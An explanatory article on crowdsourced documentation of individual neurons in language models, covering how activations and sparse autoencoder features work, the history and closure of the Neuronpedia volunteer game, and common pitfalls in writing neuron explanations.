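# Crowdsourced documentation of individual neurons in large language models: goals, methods and limits

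## What is a neuron in a language model, and what does a catalogue entry for one contain?

In crowdsourced neuron documentation, volunteers describe in plain language what individual units, or neurons, inside a language model respond to. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time; ChatGPT and similar assistants run on large ones. An automatic training process sets the model's numbers, often billions of them, and nobody assigns a purpose to any particular unit. To find out what a unit does, people have to observe it on many texts and look for a pattern.

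Much of the interest in these patterns comes from AI safety. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, argued in 2023 that a model's outputs may not reveal whether it relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception, so researchers should also look inside it. This is difficult because models have so many neurons. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the website Neuronpedia in 2023 as a reference work on neurons, soon turned it into a game for volunteers, and later rebuilt it for professional researchers. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, the site now covers 8.6 million neurons in 10 models.

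### From text to activation

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the open model OLMo, for example, the "es" at the end of "volcanoes" is a separate token. Each token becomes a vector, a list of typically hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward part (also called the "MLP") works on one token position at a time. Both parts add their results to the vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce that token next.

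Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe a neuron as a single unit that takes in values from several other units and puts out one number. In what follows, "neuron" always means a unit in a feed-forward layer. If *x* is the residual stream vector at some token, the neuron's output there, its activation, is

activation = f(w · x + b)

Here *w* is a list of weights as long as *x*. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results (the dot product), which gives a large number when *x* points in the direction of *w*. The constant *b* shifts this sum up or down. The function *f* then removes or flattens negative values. The simplest version, ReLU, turns every negative number into zero, and the common alternatives GELU and Swish are smooth approximations of it. For example, if *w* = (1, −2, 0.5), *x* = (3, 1, 2) and *b* = −0.5, the dot product is 2, adding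 *b* gives 1.5, and ReLU leaves 1.5 unchanged because it is positive.

Each neuron also has an output vector of the same length as the residual stream vector. The layer multiplies each neuron's output vector by its activation and adds the results to the stream. So a neuron has a reading side (which inputs make its activation high) and a writing side (what it adds to the stream when its activation is high). Most catalogue entries describe the reading side.

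### Gated neurons

Many newer models have a more complicated unit. In Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and OLMo, the model takes two dot products of the same vector *x* and multiplies the results:

activation = f(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Unlike an ordinary neuron's activation, which can barely fall below zero, a gated neuron's activation can be large and positive or large and negative, because the "in" product has no limit in either direction. If the gate product is large and positive and the "in" product is large and negative, the activation is strongly negative. The layer then adds the output vector with its sign reversed, which suppresses whatever the vector would otherwise promote.

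*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a viewer for these models that sorts a neuron's example texts by the signs of the two products. Gerstner and Schütze ran a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model over about 20 million tokens of text and kept, for every neuron and each of the four sign combinations, the 16 texts with the most extreme values. In their worked example, a neuron in the last layer has an output vector that points towards the word "again", so a positive activation makes "again" more likely to be the next token. Both of its input vectors point away from "again" and closely resemble each other. In 67.7% of the neuron's activations, a positive gate product combined with a negative "in" product, which made the activation negative. Gerstner and Schütze had expected most activations to be positive, because input vectors this similar should usually give products with the same sign.

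| Gate product | "In" product | Activation | Pattern in the strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive, up to 3.48 | none obvious |
| positive | negative | negative, down to −5.12 | the next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "later" |
| negative | positive | negative | none obvious |
| negative | negative | positive, at most 1.58 | "again" is the right next token, or a plausible one |

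The examples are clearly connected with "again" only when both products are negative, which happens in 17.34% of cases. The neuron then often activates on "once", as in "once again". These activations are small, so a catalogue that kept only the highest and lowest values overall would have missed them and shown a neuron with no evident meaning, or at best one related to adverbs. One description would clearly not be enough for this neuron, but Gerstner and Schütze chose it as a demonstration, so we can't infer from it how many other gated neurons are similar.

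### What researchers describe, and in what terms

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run the model that contains it (the subject model) over a large collection of text and save the passages on which the neuron's activation is highest (its top-activating examples). An explainer, which may be a person or another language model, writes an explanation, a short statement in ordinary language of what the neuron responds to, usually from such examples. Some catalogues also score each explanation by how well a further model, the simulator, can predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone.

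Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the passages that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of groups, each of which activates the neuron because of a different concept. A neuron with only one group has one meaning. For the others, *NeuronScope* aims to explain each group separately. Neuronpedia's entry for the first neuron of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, shows what such a mixture might look like. An explanation by GPT-5 lists mentions of a particular basketball player, runs of repeated numerals and patterns resembling ASCII art. An older explanation by GPT-4-turbo, on the same page, lists only "words that indicate personal names or locations."

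Superposition is a common explanation for why one neuron can respond to several concepts. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains that, on this hypothesis, a model often has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. It can do so if each concept is represented by a pattern across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many such patterns.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to separate the concepts again. Its encoder turns the model's activations at a given layer into a much longer list of numbers, and a penalty during training pushes the encoder to keep few of them active at once. A decoder approximately reconstructs the original activations from the list, and training reduces the difference between the two. Ideally, each number tracks one concept. Each number also corresponds to a direction in the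 model's activations, which researchers call a feature. Hussein and colleagues stress that much about SAEs remains poorly understood. Researchers also disagree about whether features are better units to describe than neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

### A Neuronpedia page, part by part

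Neuronpedia gives neurons and SAE features very similar pages. The example here is an SAE feature, not a neuron. Neuronpedia lists it as number 647 of 131,072 in an SAE that the researcher Andy Arditi published for layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

The explanations are at the top, each with its author. The feature has two, both by language models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the single word "game", using a method that Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* says forces concise explanations. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the other at a user's request: "The neuron primarily detects occurrences of the word 'game.'" (Explainers often call features "neurons" too.) Visitors can vote on explanations and add their own, according to Neuronpedia's guide *SAE Features*, and some explanations have a score of up to 100.

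The evidence for these explanations is the example texts, which are the passages on which the feature was most active, with the activation at each token. Gemini received only the token with the highest activation and a window of 24 tokens around it, so it could not take into account anything further back in the passage, such as the topic of the whole article.

The activation density, shown next to the examples, is the share of tokens on which the feature is active at all. For this feature it is 0.042%, or about one token in 2,400. A low density fits a narrow explanation such as "game", which would be hard to believe for a unit that fired on every tenth token.

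Two further lists show which output tokens the feature's direction raises and lowers most when converted straight into logits. The ten most raised tokens include "Games", "games", the Persian word for "game" and the Chinese character for "play", but also "Subscribe", "municipal" and "_trial", which have no obvious connection with games. The lowered tokens ("smith", "ideology", "Weekly" and so on) look like noise. All the values are small, between 0.06 and 0.08 in size, and they leave out whatever the layers after layer 11 do with the feature, so they are at most a hint about its effect. Still, the Persian and Chinese words suggest that the feature may stand for games in general, in which case o4-mini's explanation, "the word 'game'", is too narrow.

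A visitor can check this in the test box, which runs the model on any text they type and shows the feature's activation at each token. They could enter a sentence about chess that never uses the word "game", or the Persian word by itself. *Announcing Neuronpedia* (Lin and Bloom, 2024) explains that the box is provided because top-activating examples can mislead. It demonstrates the box with a feature that seemed to be about Star Wars, which activated on the names "Obi-Wan" and "Palpatine" in a test sentence. That supports the explanation, but a sentence about another science-fiction film would have been a harder test, because it could have shown that the explanation was too narrow.

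On the rest of the page, users can bookmark the feature, add it to a list, or leave a comment. Each page has a fixed address for sharing.

Pages for actual neurons tend to be less tidy. For neuron 2478 in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia has two explanations uploaded by users. One is "Games and recreational activities" and the other is a list that runs from basketball and poker to netbooks and C++. GPT-4-turbo's explanation of the same neuron is "numbers, punctuations, and academic context-related words." Neuron 2405 in the same layer has three explanations with nothing in common: "and or in", "Sentences about negative news", and one from GPT-4-turbo about numbers such as ages and counts. None of these six explanations has a score. The neurons could be polysemantic, with each explanation covering only some of what the neuron responds to, or some of the explanations could be wrong. To find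 out, a visitor would have to go through the examples and test the neuron on new text.

### Catalogues before the volunteers

Two earlier catalogues supplied much of what Neuronpedia started with. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, put one of them, Neuroscope, online in 2022. It has a page for each neuron in a range of small models, showing the 20 passages that activate the neuron most, drawn from as many as nine billion tokens of text. On one of these pages, for a model with a single layer, the neuron activates on "the" after "love", apparently in the comments on arts and crafts blogs. Readers have to spot and describe such patterns themselves. Gerstner and Schütze point out that Neuroscope provides little beyond the passages and has not been updated to cover newer models.

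In May 2023, OpenAI released a catalogue that added written explanations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a GPT-2 model. According to OpenAI's notes on the data, this was GPT-2 XL, the largest version, which has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each. No group of people had inspected neurons on a similar scale, but OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did. Lin built the first versions of Neuronpedia that same year, using data and tools from both catalogues.

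## How did a game recruit volunteers to explain neurons, and why did it close?

Johnny Lin began building Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023, after moving on from his previous startup. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, had put him in touch with William Saunders, who informally advised him on what software might help safety research. The first version was a plain reference site where visitors could do little more than browse random neurons. Three weeks into the work, Lin had built a game on top of it, and he asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, to test it. He also asked them not to share it on other forums yet, so most of the first players probably already knew something about the subject.

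### A "Wikipedia for neurons"

Lin wanted players to build Neuronpedia into the Wikipedia for neurons. His stated goals were to increase understanding of AI so that people could build it more safely, and to get the public interested in AI safety. Players needed no technical knowledge, and he hoped some would later change jobs or take up research. He planned for millions of people to play every day, as they do the *New York Times* crossword, and to compete on leaderboards by country and region. Companies would post new versions of their models as "campaigns" for players to work through.

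Lin (2025) recalled in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that he had also hoped to use the answers to fine-tune models (train them further on specific examples) until they could explain neurons accurately. A language model would score each human explanation to identify which were worth training on. If this had worked, a few thousand human answers could have improved machine explanations of millions of neurons. Lin did not report finishing such a model.

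Anton Makiievskyi commented on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects such as this one, that he had enjoyed the game but couldn't see how naming neurons would help AI safety. He also asked whether the network could write the explanations itself. Lin replied that GPT-4 had written the existing explanations and they weren't very good, so he wanted people's help. He also expected to learn from how players worked, such as which passages they looked at and which neurons they found easy.

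Lin argued more tentatively that the game could improve safety. People did not use GPT-2 Small as a chatbot, but he thought lessons from small models might carry over to larger ones. He suggested that players might one day identify a neuron, or a group of neurons, connected with violent actions, and that developers could then reduce its influence. He conceded that this might make the model worse in other ways, and described himself as fairly new to AI.

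### One turn of play

The first campaign covered the 3,072 neurons in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. Lin described the game as word association. Each neuron was a "puzzle", and the passages that activated it most strongly were the "clues".

Suppose a neuron's strongest activations fell on "basketball", "poker" and "chess". Below the clues, the player saw any explanations the neuron already had, often just the one by GPT-4. If GPT-4 had written "numbers and punctuation", the player could type "games" instead. The site then ran OpenAI's scoring tool, which gave a higher score the closer the simulator's predictions came to the neuron's real activations. Players could see whether they had beaten the neuron's high score.

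A player who liked an existing explanation could click on it to vote for it, and the game moved straight on to the next neuron. Players could also skip a neuron, and they earned a point either way. One player complained that a point for skipping made all points feel meaningless, but Lin had worried that if only votes earned points, players would have a reason to vote for explanations they thought were bad.

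By default, the game did not show an explanation's author or score. Players who switched to an "advanced mode" could see both and test the neuron on their own text. If someone found a passage that activated a neuron more strongly than any of the saved ones, the site did not re-score existing explanations, although Lin said on Manifund that he would like to do so if he had the resources.

### Obstacles for new players

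The beta version lost some players within minutes. It let newcomers try a puzzle but required them to log in before it would accept their answer, at first only with an account on GitHub, a site for programmers. One visitor solved the first puzzle and left at the login page. Another logged in and found that the game had discarded the answer and moved on to a different neuron. The server also ran out of memory and crashed. Lin fixed most of these problems quickly and later added logins by email, Apple and Google, which a game for the general public was likely to need.

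The example texts caused a problem that was harder to fix. About half of them came from OpenWebText, a collection of text scraped from the web, and one player noticed that several seemed to be erotica. Lin first looked for a way to leave out the affected neurons, but nearly all neurons had at least one example that was explicit or that a filter flagged as explicit. He settled for an optional filter based on a list of bad words, which hid the passages containing those words but still showed the neuron.

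Lin left the filter off by default because he expected explanations to be more accurate if players could see all the evidence. If a neuron responds to sexual or violent language, for example, the filter would hide the passages that reveal its meaning, and the player would have to guess from the rest.

### The cost of scoring

Lin paid about $0.24 to score each explanation a player submitted. Bills and colleagues, who developed the method at OpenAI, had called their overall procedure "quite compute intensive". Lin was using his own money, so he limited players to three new explanations a day, and soon raised the limit to ten. One contributor still reached the limit after about 20 puzzles, and another had reached the earlier limit of three just as the game was becoming interesting.

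At $0.24 per scored explanation, a player who used the full ten every day would have cost Lin $2.40 a day. Scoring one new explanation for every neuron in layer 6 would have cost about $740, which one person could afford. Doing the same for the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had already explained with GPT-4, would have cost about $74,000. If a million people had played daily, as Lin hoped, and each had submitted a single explanation, scoring would have cost $240,000 a day. The game could not have grown to near that size unless scoring became much cheaper or most explanations went unscored.

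Players suggested ways around the limit. One offered to keep going past it without automatic scores and let other players' votes decide. Another proposed scoring an explanation only after it had enough votes. Lin liked the idea, but most explanations had few votes or none, so he couldn't yet say how many would be enough. Instead, he added a list of drafts where players could save explanations to submit later.

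### Votes, duplicates and neurons with several meanings

Votes cost Lin nothing to process, but similar explanations could split the vote. The site rejected an explanation only if it exactly repeated an existing one, so "banana" and "bananas" could both appear under the same neuron. Lin pointed out that a worse explanation could then win. If three players vote for "banana", three for "bananas" and four for "cherry", then "cherry" comes first, even though six of the ten players voted for "banana" or "bananas".

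This was one reason the game showed existing explanations from the start, although players warned that seeing them might influence people's own answers. Lin considered a stricter check, in which GPT-4 would compare each new explanation with the old ones. If two were nearly the same, the site would discard the new one and record a vote for the old one. But explanations with almost the same wording can get very different scores, so a check that matched them too readily would have discarded improvements.

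The game also gave players no way to vote against an explanation or report that none fitted. They could skip, but a skip might mean that the player was tired, the puzzle was hard, or the neuron had no single meaning. Lin agreed with a player that it would be useful to know when a neuron had no single meaning, and that skipping didn't record this.

Polysemantic neurons made all of this worse. Neel Nanda, whose Neuroscope supplied some of the data, thought they were a "pretty insurmountable problem" for this kind of project, though he didn't think they ruled out the website. He suggested a button for marking a neuron as a polysemantic mess. Another player wanted to list the meanings separately, such as "the letter c in the middle of a word" and "names of towns near Berlin".

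Lin saw two ways to handle a neuron with several meanings. Players could join the meanings with "or" in one long explanation, which the scorer would judge as a whole. With four or five meanings this would become unwieldy, and somebody could submit the same list in a different order as a new explanation. Alternatively, players could write a separate explanation for each meaning. Two explanations could then both be right, so the site would have to replace the single vote per player with ranked voting or let players choose several explanations. The page for each neuron already allowed several votes, but the game allowed only one to keep players moving.

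### The role-playing version

Later in 2023 Lin released version 1.0, which looked much more like an ordinary video game. He now described the idea as "Geoguessr for AI", after a game in which players guess where a photograph was taken. Each player had a character that moved through a pixel-art world, gained levels, and collected equipment and potions. People could play on a phone, and a leaderboard ranked them.

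In Explain Mode, players looked at a neuron's strongest examples and explained the neuron, as they had in the beta version. In Dig Mode, they checked whether explanations were accurate. Checking is duller than contributing something new on most volunteer projects, but here it earned players "Bones", a currency they could spend in a shop on things like colourful hats for themselves and their character's pet.

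Lin also hoped that Dig Mode would compensate for a weakness in the automatic scores. He gave the example of a neuron that activates most strongly on the word "cat" in "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat". The best explanation would be "cat with a color before it", but the scorer often gave a higher score to "the word 'cat'" because it didn't take enough account of the surrounding words. A player could therefore lose points for being more precise. Other players judging the explanations might notice the colours. But Lin hadn't yet connected the two modes when he released version 1.0, so judgments in Dig Mode did not count towards anyone's score. They would also have arrived too late to give players immediate feedback, since another player would first have to find and judge the explanation.

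He considered two other remedies. One was to train a model specifically for scoring, and he thought players had by then supplied enough explanations to do so. The other, which a player called duck_master had suggested, was to score some explanations with fixed text patterns instead of AI. A rule such as "a colour followed by 'cat'" is easy to check exactly, but fixed patterns would not work for a neuron that responds to something like bad news.

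These problems came from a difference between neurons and ordinary puzzles. Wordle has one right word, and everybody can see when a player has found it, but nobody knows the right answer for a neuron, or whether a short one exists. Lin noted that players might therefore miss the best explanation, or feel that the results were unfair. The designer of a pure entertainment game could produce thousands of easy puzzles that made people feel clever, but researchers needed answers for the model's actual neurons. Lin thought that better game design could overcome this, and that some players cared enough about AI safety to continue even if the game was less gripping than *Zelda* or *Mario*.

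### How much did players contribute?

Lin published counts on three occasions. They probably do not all measure the same thing.

| Source of the count | Explanations | Checks by players | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of version 1.0, covering the beta period in 2023 | more than 3,000, from players | more than 2,000 explanations verified | more than 500 |
| Update on Manifund, on or soon after 31 January 2024 | about 20,000 | about 10,000 verifications ("digs") | not given |
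| Lin's retrospective, 31 March 2025 | more than 10,000, "user-submitted" | not given | not given |

The number of explanations seems to fall by half between the second count and the third, perhaps because the 20,000 on Manifund included explanations by language models, while Lin later counted only those users submitted. He did not explain the difference. The checks are also hard to compare, because 10,000 verifications could cover far fewer than 10,000 explanations if several players checked the same one.

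During the beta period, players submitted about six explanations for every vote cast. GPT-4's explanations could receive those votes too, so most of the players' explanations can't have received any. Any quality control at that stage must have come from the automatic scorer and from digging. Lin reported that about half of the players' explanations scored higher than GPT-4's, but the significance of that result depends heavily on how reliable the scorer was.

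None of the counts includes the number of players, so a few thousand explanations could have come from several hundred casual visitors or a dozen enthusiasts. The difference matters because the project wanted to reach the general public. Some players were certainly enthusiasts. In early 2024, Lin thanked three contributors by username, including duck_master, for explaining neurons he was using in his own tests.

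### The money

When the beta version launched, Neuronpedia had no income or backers. Lin worked on it full time and paid for the servers himself. His first donors came through Manifund, where Austin Chen, who had a budget to give to projects of his choice, contributed $2,500 for the work already done. Chen thought the website was polished and estimated that it would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 to commission. But he couldn't tell whether the game was fun enough to spread by itself, and he was even less sure whether it would be useful for AI safety.

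Lin received a larger grant in 2023. Joel Becker, another Manifund user, congratulated him on a grant from "EV", probably Effective Ventures, a charity in the effective altruism movement. Lin replied that he now needed $25,000 less, which suggests the grant was for that amount. It was probably also the three-month grant that was about to run out when he released version 1.0.

By 9 February 2024 this money had run out, and Lin was again paying for Neuronpedia himself. He was working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the programming, design and maintenance alone. He asked for $250,000 to run the site for a year, of which about $90,000 would go on taxes and the rest on servers, contractors and his living costs. His request described Neuronpedia as a platform for interpretability researchers, no longer as a game. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from advanced AI,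 later funded the platform for a year.

### Why the game closed

When he launched the game, Lin had published a list of ten ways in which it could fail:

- too few people might care about AI safety;
- neurons might be the wrong unit to study, and Neuronpedia might be unable to adapt;
- even the best human explanations might not be good;
- the scoring method might be bad and impossible to improve;
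- the game might not be engaging enough;
- bugs might ruin it;
- the money might run out;
- AI companies might shut it down, for example with copyright claims;
- abusive users and spam might get out of control;
- the work might be too slow to stop a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

Within a few months he had run into several of these. The money ran out, and Lin named the scoring method as one of the game's most significant flaws. But the second item did most to change Neuronpedia's purpose. Several researchers who commented on the beta version told him that single neurons were the wrong unit, or at least not enough. Two commenters, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs, and a third researcher, Aidan Ewart, then supplied features from sparse autoencoders, which Lin added to version 1.0 alongside the neurons. Only about 3,000 of the features were usable, and about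 800 of those activated rather weakly.

Far more features became available soon after, when OpenAI released a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 Small with roughly 325,000 active features. *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions* (Lin, 2024) compared these features with the model's neurons. Lin gave the model a passage about the *Odyssey* and looked at the 25 neurons and the 25 features that responded most strongly. He counted a neuron or feature as a match if the same word activated it in the passage and in its top-activating examples. All 25 features matched, but only four neurons did, and most of those four also responded to unrelated words.

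Lin judged the matches himself in this informal test, which favoured features less clearly than the totals suggest. Of the 25 features, 22 came from the model's first layer, where many features just detect a particular token. He also reported in *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions* that features did worse in later layers, and that neurons compared reasonably well with them in layers 6 to 9. The game's first campaign had been about layer 6, so the players had been working where neurons were at less of a disadvantage. Still, Lin called the neuron results a disaster, and he ended by asking researchers to upload their own features.

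Joseph Bloom, a researcher who had trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, became Lin's closest collaborator. Lin first uploaded about 3,000 of Bloom's features for each of the model's 12 layers, and was delighted by how easily he found interesting ones. Soon the site had pages for about 295,000 features. In the same update on Manifund, Lin announced that Neuronpedia was "fully pivoting" to tools for researchers and "sunsetting previous gamification goals."

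Lin later explained that, with Bloom's guidance, he had concluded that a game was not the most valuable use of an interpretability platform, because it served "one facet of a specific research question". Researchers wanted to search features, test them on new text and share them, and only some researchers had any use for human explanations. Lin did not say that the game had failed to attract players or that he had closed it for lack of money. But money is hard to rule out as a factor, since he had to find a new funder during the same weeks he changed course.

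There were probably too many features for volunteers to explain in any case. In early 2024 Lin reported 20,000 explanations, produced in about half a year. Even if players had written all of them, at that rate they would have needed around seven years to write one explanation for each of Bloom's features, which came from a small model that was already five years old. By March 2025 Neuronpedia held more than 50 million explanations. Language models had written nearly all of them, and players had written about one in 5,000.

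Machine explanations also became much cheaper after the game closed. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that its method could interpret 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000. The Llama figure is less than a tenth of a cent per feature, whereas Lin had paid 24 cents to score one volunteer's explanation. Cheaper scoring would have removed the need for the daily limit, but it would also have weakened the case for asking volunteers to write first drafts.

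### Other volunteer projects

As of 2026, no other volunteer project or game of similar size seems to have worked on the neurons or features of language models. When Lin launched the beta, another developer was already working on Residual Viewer, a similar tool in which users would describe directions in the residual stream. Lin admired it and suggested they talk, but there is no sign that the tool ever attracted many contributors.

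The nearest later work is *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a paper from the computer vision conference CVPR, in which people rate explanations that automated methods have already produced. Such ratings are expensive and often inconsistent, and raters usually see only the inputs with the highest activations. The paper proposes choosing the inputs most useful for judging whether an explanation is right, which cut the number of inputs needed for the same accuracy by a factor of about 13. A statistical method then combines the ratings, allowing for raters' mistakes. This task is closer to Dig Mode than to Explain Mode, and the paper addresses the problem Lin had with his daily limit, which was how to get the most out of each judgement when judgements cost money.

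Neuronpedia still accepts explanations and votes from the public, but it no longer awards points or hats. In 2026 it also invited outsiders to investigate why a new method of labelling features works and to write up the results, which requires much more expertise than a word-association game.

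## How does someone write an explanation, and what misleads them?

A good explanation covers the tokens that activate a neuron and excludes those that don't.

### From examples to a sentence

The strongest examples for one invented neuron are "simmer for 20 minutes", "chill for two hours" and "bake for 45 minutes", all with activations of about 9. The activation at each token is high only on "minutes" and "hours", and zero on "simmer" and "bake", although the obvious first guess, "cooking instructions", fits every passage.

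The writer next looks at weaker activations, at about 4 or 5, and finds passages such as "jailed for six years" and "suspended for ten days". These have nothing to do with cooking, so a better guess is "units of time after 'for' and a number".

The last step before revising is to test sentences that could prove the guess wrong. "Boil the pasta for nine minutes" would not distinguish between the two guesses, because both predict a high activation. The sentences below are more useful (their activations are also invented).

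| Test sentence | What the writer wants to know | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Whisk the eggs and fold in the flour. | Is cooking enough? | 0 |
| She lived in Lima for three years. | Does the pattern hold outside recipes? | 5.2, on "years" |
| The talks took three years. | Is a length of time enough without "for"? | 0.3, on "years" |
| He paid for three tickets. | Are "for" and a number enough? | 0.2, on "tickets" |
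| They waited for several weeks. | Does the number have to be exact? | 4.8, on "weeks" |

The last result shows that "a number" was too narrow, so the revised explanation might be "units of time in phrases like 'for 20 minutes' or 'for several weeks', strongest in recipes".

Writers also have to remember that GPT-2 and similar models process text from left to right, so a neuron's activation at a token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. If a neuron activates on "for" itself, the explanation "the word 'for' before a length of time" can't be quite right, because the model has not reached the length of time yet.

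Automated explainers benefit from the same steps. Bills and colleagues raised their scores by asking GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and then revise its explanation using the neuron's activations on them. *NeuronScope* also feeds activations back to the explainer over several rounds, and its explanations of neurons in three open models scored higher than those from single-attempt methods. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, looked for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. These sentences were better at exposing wrong explanations and revealed biases in existing methods.

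An explainer that sees only the top examples has very little evidence. In OpenAI's original method, GPT-4 saw the five excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly, out of 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each. A neuron that activates on 1% of tokens would have about 38,000 activations in that collection, nearly all of them outside those five excerpts. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore gives guidelines for writing explanations that hold for a broader range of activating passages.

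Real cases are often less tidy than the invented one. In a series of comments on Neuronpedia, apparently all about one feature, a player objected that "historical" was too broad for something that activated on Greek and Persian figures. Another suggestion was that the feature activated on titles containing "the" or "of". To test it, a player typed a sentence about a video game with the names "Itherael the Archangel of Fate and Deckard Cain the Elder". The feature activated on both uses of "the", but only very weakly on the second. The suggestion also didn't explain "Majora's Mask", "Zeus" and "Obi-Wan", which had activations within 5% of the highest value. Somebody proposed that these names might be likely to be followed by a title, as in "Zeus the God of Lightning". Then a player found that "Sun Tzu" and "Albus Dumbledore" activated the feature too. The players had ruled out several explanations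 but hadn't found one that covered all the examples.

### Patterns that depend on the text collection

Even a clear pattern in the strongest examples can disappear when a researcher uses different texts. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers studied the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer uses to represent a whole sentence. They called these numbers neurons, but "units" is a safer name here because the numbers are entries in a vector, not feed-forward neurons.

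On questions from Quora, unit 221 was most active for sentences asking about the meaning of a song. On one set of Wikipedia passages, its strongest examples were about historical events, and many began with a date. In novels, its strongest examples described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who saw only the Quora questions could have written "questions about song lyrics" and found no reason to doubt it.

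To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT: the Quora questions, the novels and two sets of Wikipedia text. Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the strongest examples for a randomly chosen unit. Others contained the strongest examples for a random direction (a random weighted sum of all the units), and the rest contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not which of the three kinds it was.

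Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of the 25 units, 27 of the 33 random directions and 4 of the 29 random sets. Across the four collections, each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The annotators found patterns about as often for random directions as for units, so a pattern in a unit's top ten sentences was no evidence that BERT used that particular unit to represent anything.

Part of the reason is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be close to each other and share a topic. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the top sentences differ between collections. A few unusual sentences were among the strongest examples for many units (one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among them for 56 units), but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most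 unusual 10% of sentences.

Some patterns did hold in all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five bands by how strongly they activated a unit, then checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. This happened for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four, which is still far more than expected by chance. The words involved were mostly very common ones such as "can", "is" and "that", which a person looking for a theme would probably ignore.

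The annotators were another source of error. In 11 of the random sets, only one of the two annotators found a pattern. Counting the four sets where both did, at least one person saw a pattern in more than half of the sets of random sentences. This is worrying for a catalogue in which only one volunteer may have looked at a neuron.

We can't tell from the study how often players of Neuronpedia made this mistake. Unlike the BERT annotators, they saw activations token by token, and they were explaining neurons in a different model and a different part of the network. But Neuronpedia's examples for SAE features of GPT-2 Small come from one collection of web text, so the same risk exists. Before trusting an explanation, a player could at least test the neuron on a recipe, a legal contract and some dialogue from a novel.

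### Themes and exact words

The player duck_master advised others that many neurons respond to specific keywords or turns of phrase, while most of the automatic suggestions described vague sentiments or topics. duck_master guessed that many were in effect regular expressions, patterns that programmers use to search for exact strings of text.

People read a passage for what it is about, so they may explain a neuron by topic. This can mislead them, because passages that share a word also tend to share a topic. One player on Neuronpedia thought a neuron was about sport, then noticed that the weaker examples from outside sport also contained numbers, including one about ozone levels in Los Angeles. The neuron may have responded to words near numbers, which are common in sports reports. Another player corrected "measurements" to units and descriptions of measurements, because the strongest activations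 were on words like "long" and "metres", not on figures like "120".

Language models make the same mistake. The web page for *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 explained one neuron as "words ending in 'amy'" when it received the text as a list of tokens with their activations. It wrote "adjectives related to texture" when it received ordinary text with square brackets around the active tokens. Words like "creamy" and "foamy" fit both explanations, but a name like "Bellamy" fits only the first. Human raters gave the first explanation 4.2 out of 5 and the second 2.6.

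A list of tokens isn't always the better format, however. Lee and colleagues compared five formats, and with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, raters gave the token list the lowest average score (3.5). Plain text followed by a list of the active tokens scored highest, at 4.3. With GPT-4, the differences were not statistically significant.

The regex theory probably works better in some parts of a model than in others. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) described 1,000 SAE features per layer in GPT-2 Small and a Gemma model in *Semantic Regexes*, and they needed longer and more abstract descriptions for later layers. If neurons follow the same trend, looking for the exact word is a good approach in early layers but less reliable in later ones. A Neuronpedia player was pleased to find a feature that responded to plot summaries without depending on particular tokens.

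### Earlier answers

Because the game showed existing explanations from the start, a player might read "words about emotions" before looking at the examples, notice the emotional words first, and accept the explanation with a click. Psychologists call this pull towards an earlier answer anchoring. One player felt it happening and avoided looking at the suggestion until he had formed his own opinion. He proposed hiding earlier explanations until players clicked to reveal them.

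Lin was interested in the idea, but he does not seem to have compared players who saw earlier explanations with players who didn't, so the size of the effect is unknown. The site could have hidden the explanations until the player typed a first answer and still checked for duplicates afterwards. This would also have shown whether players reached the same answer independently. Independent agreement is much better evidence than several votes for an explanation the voters have just read.

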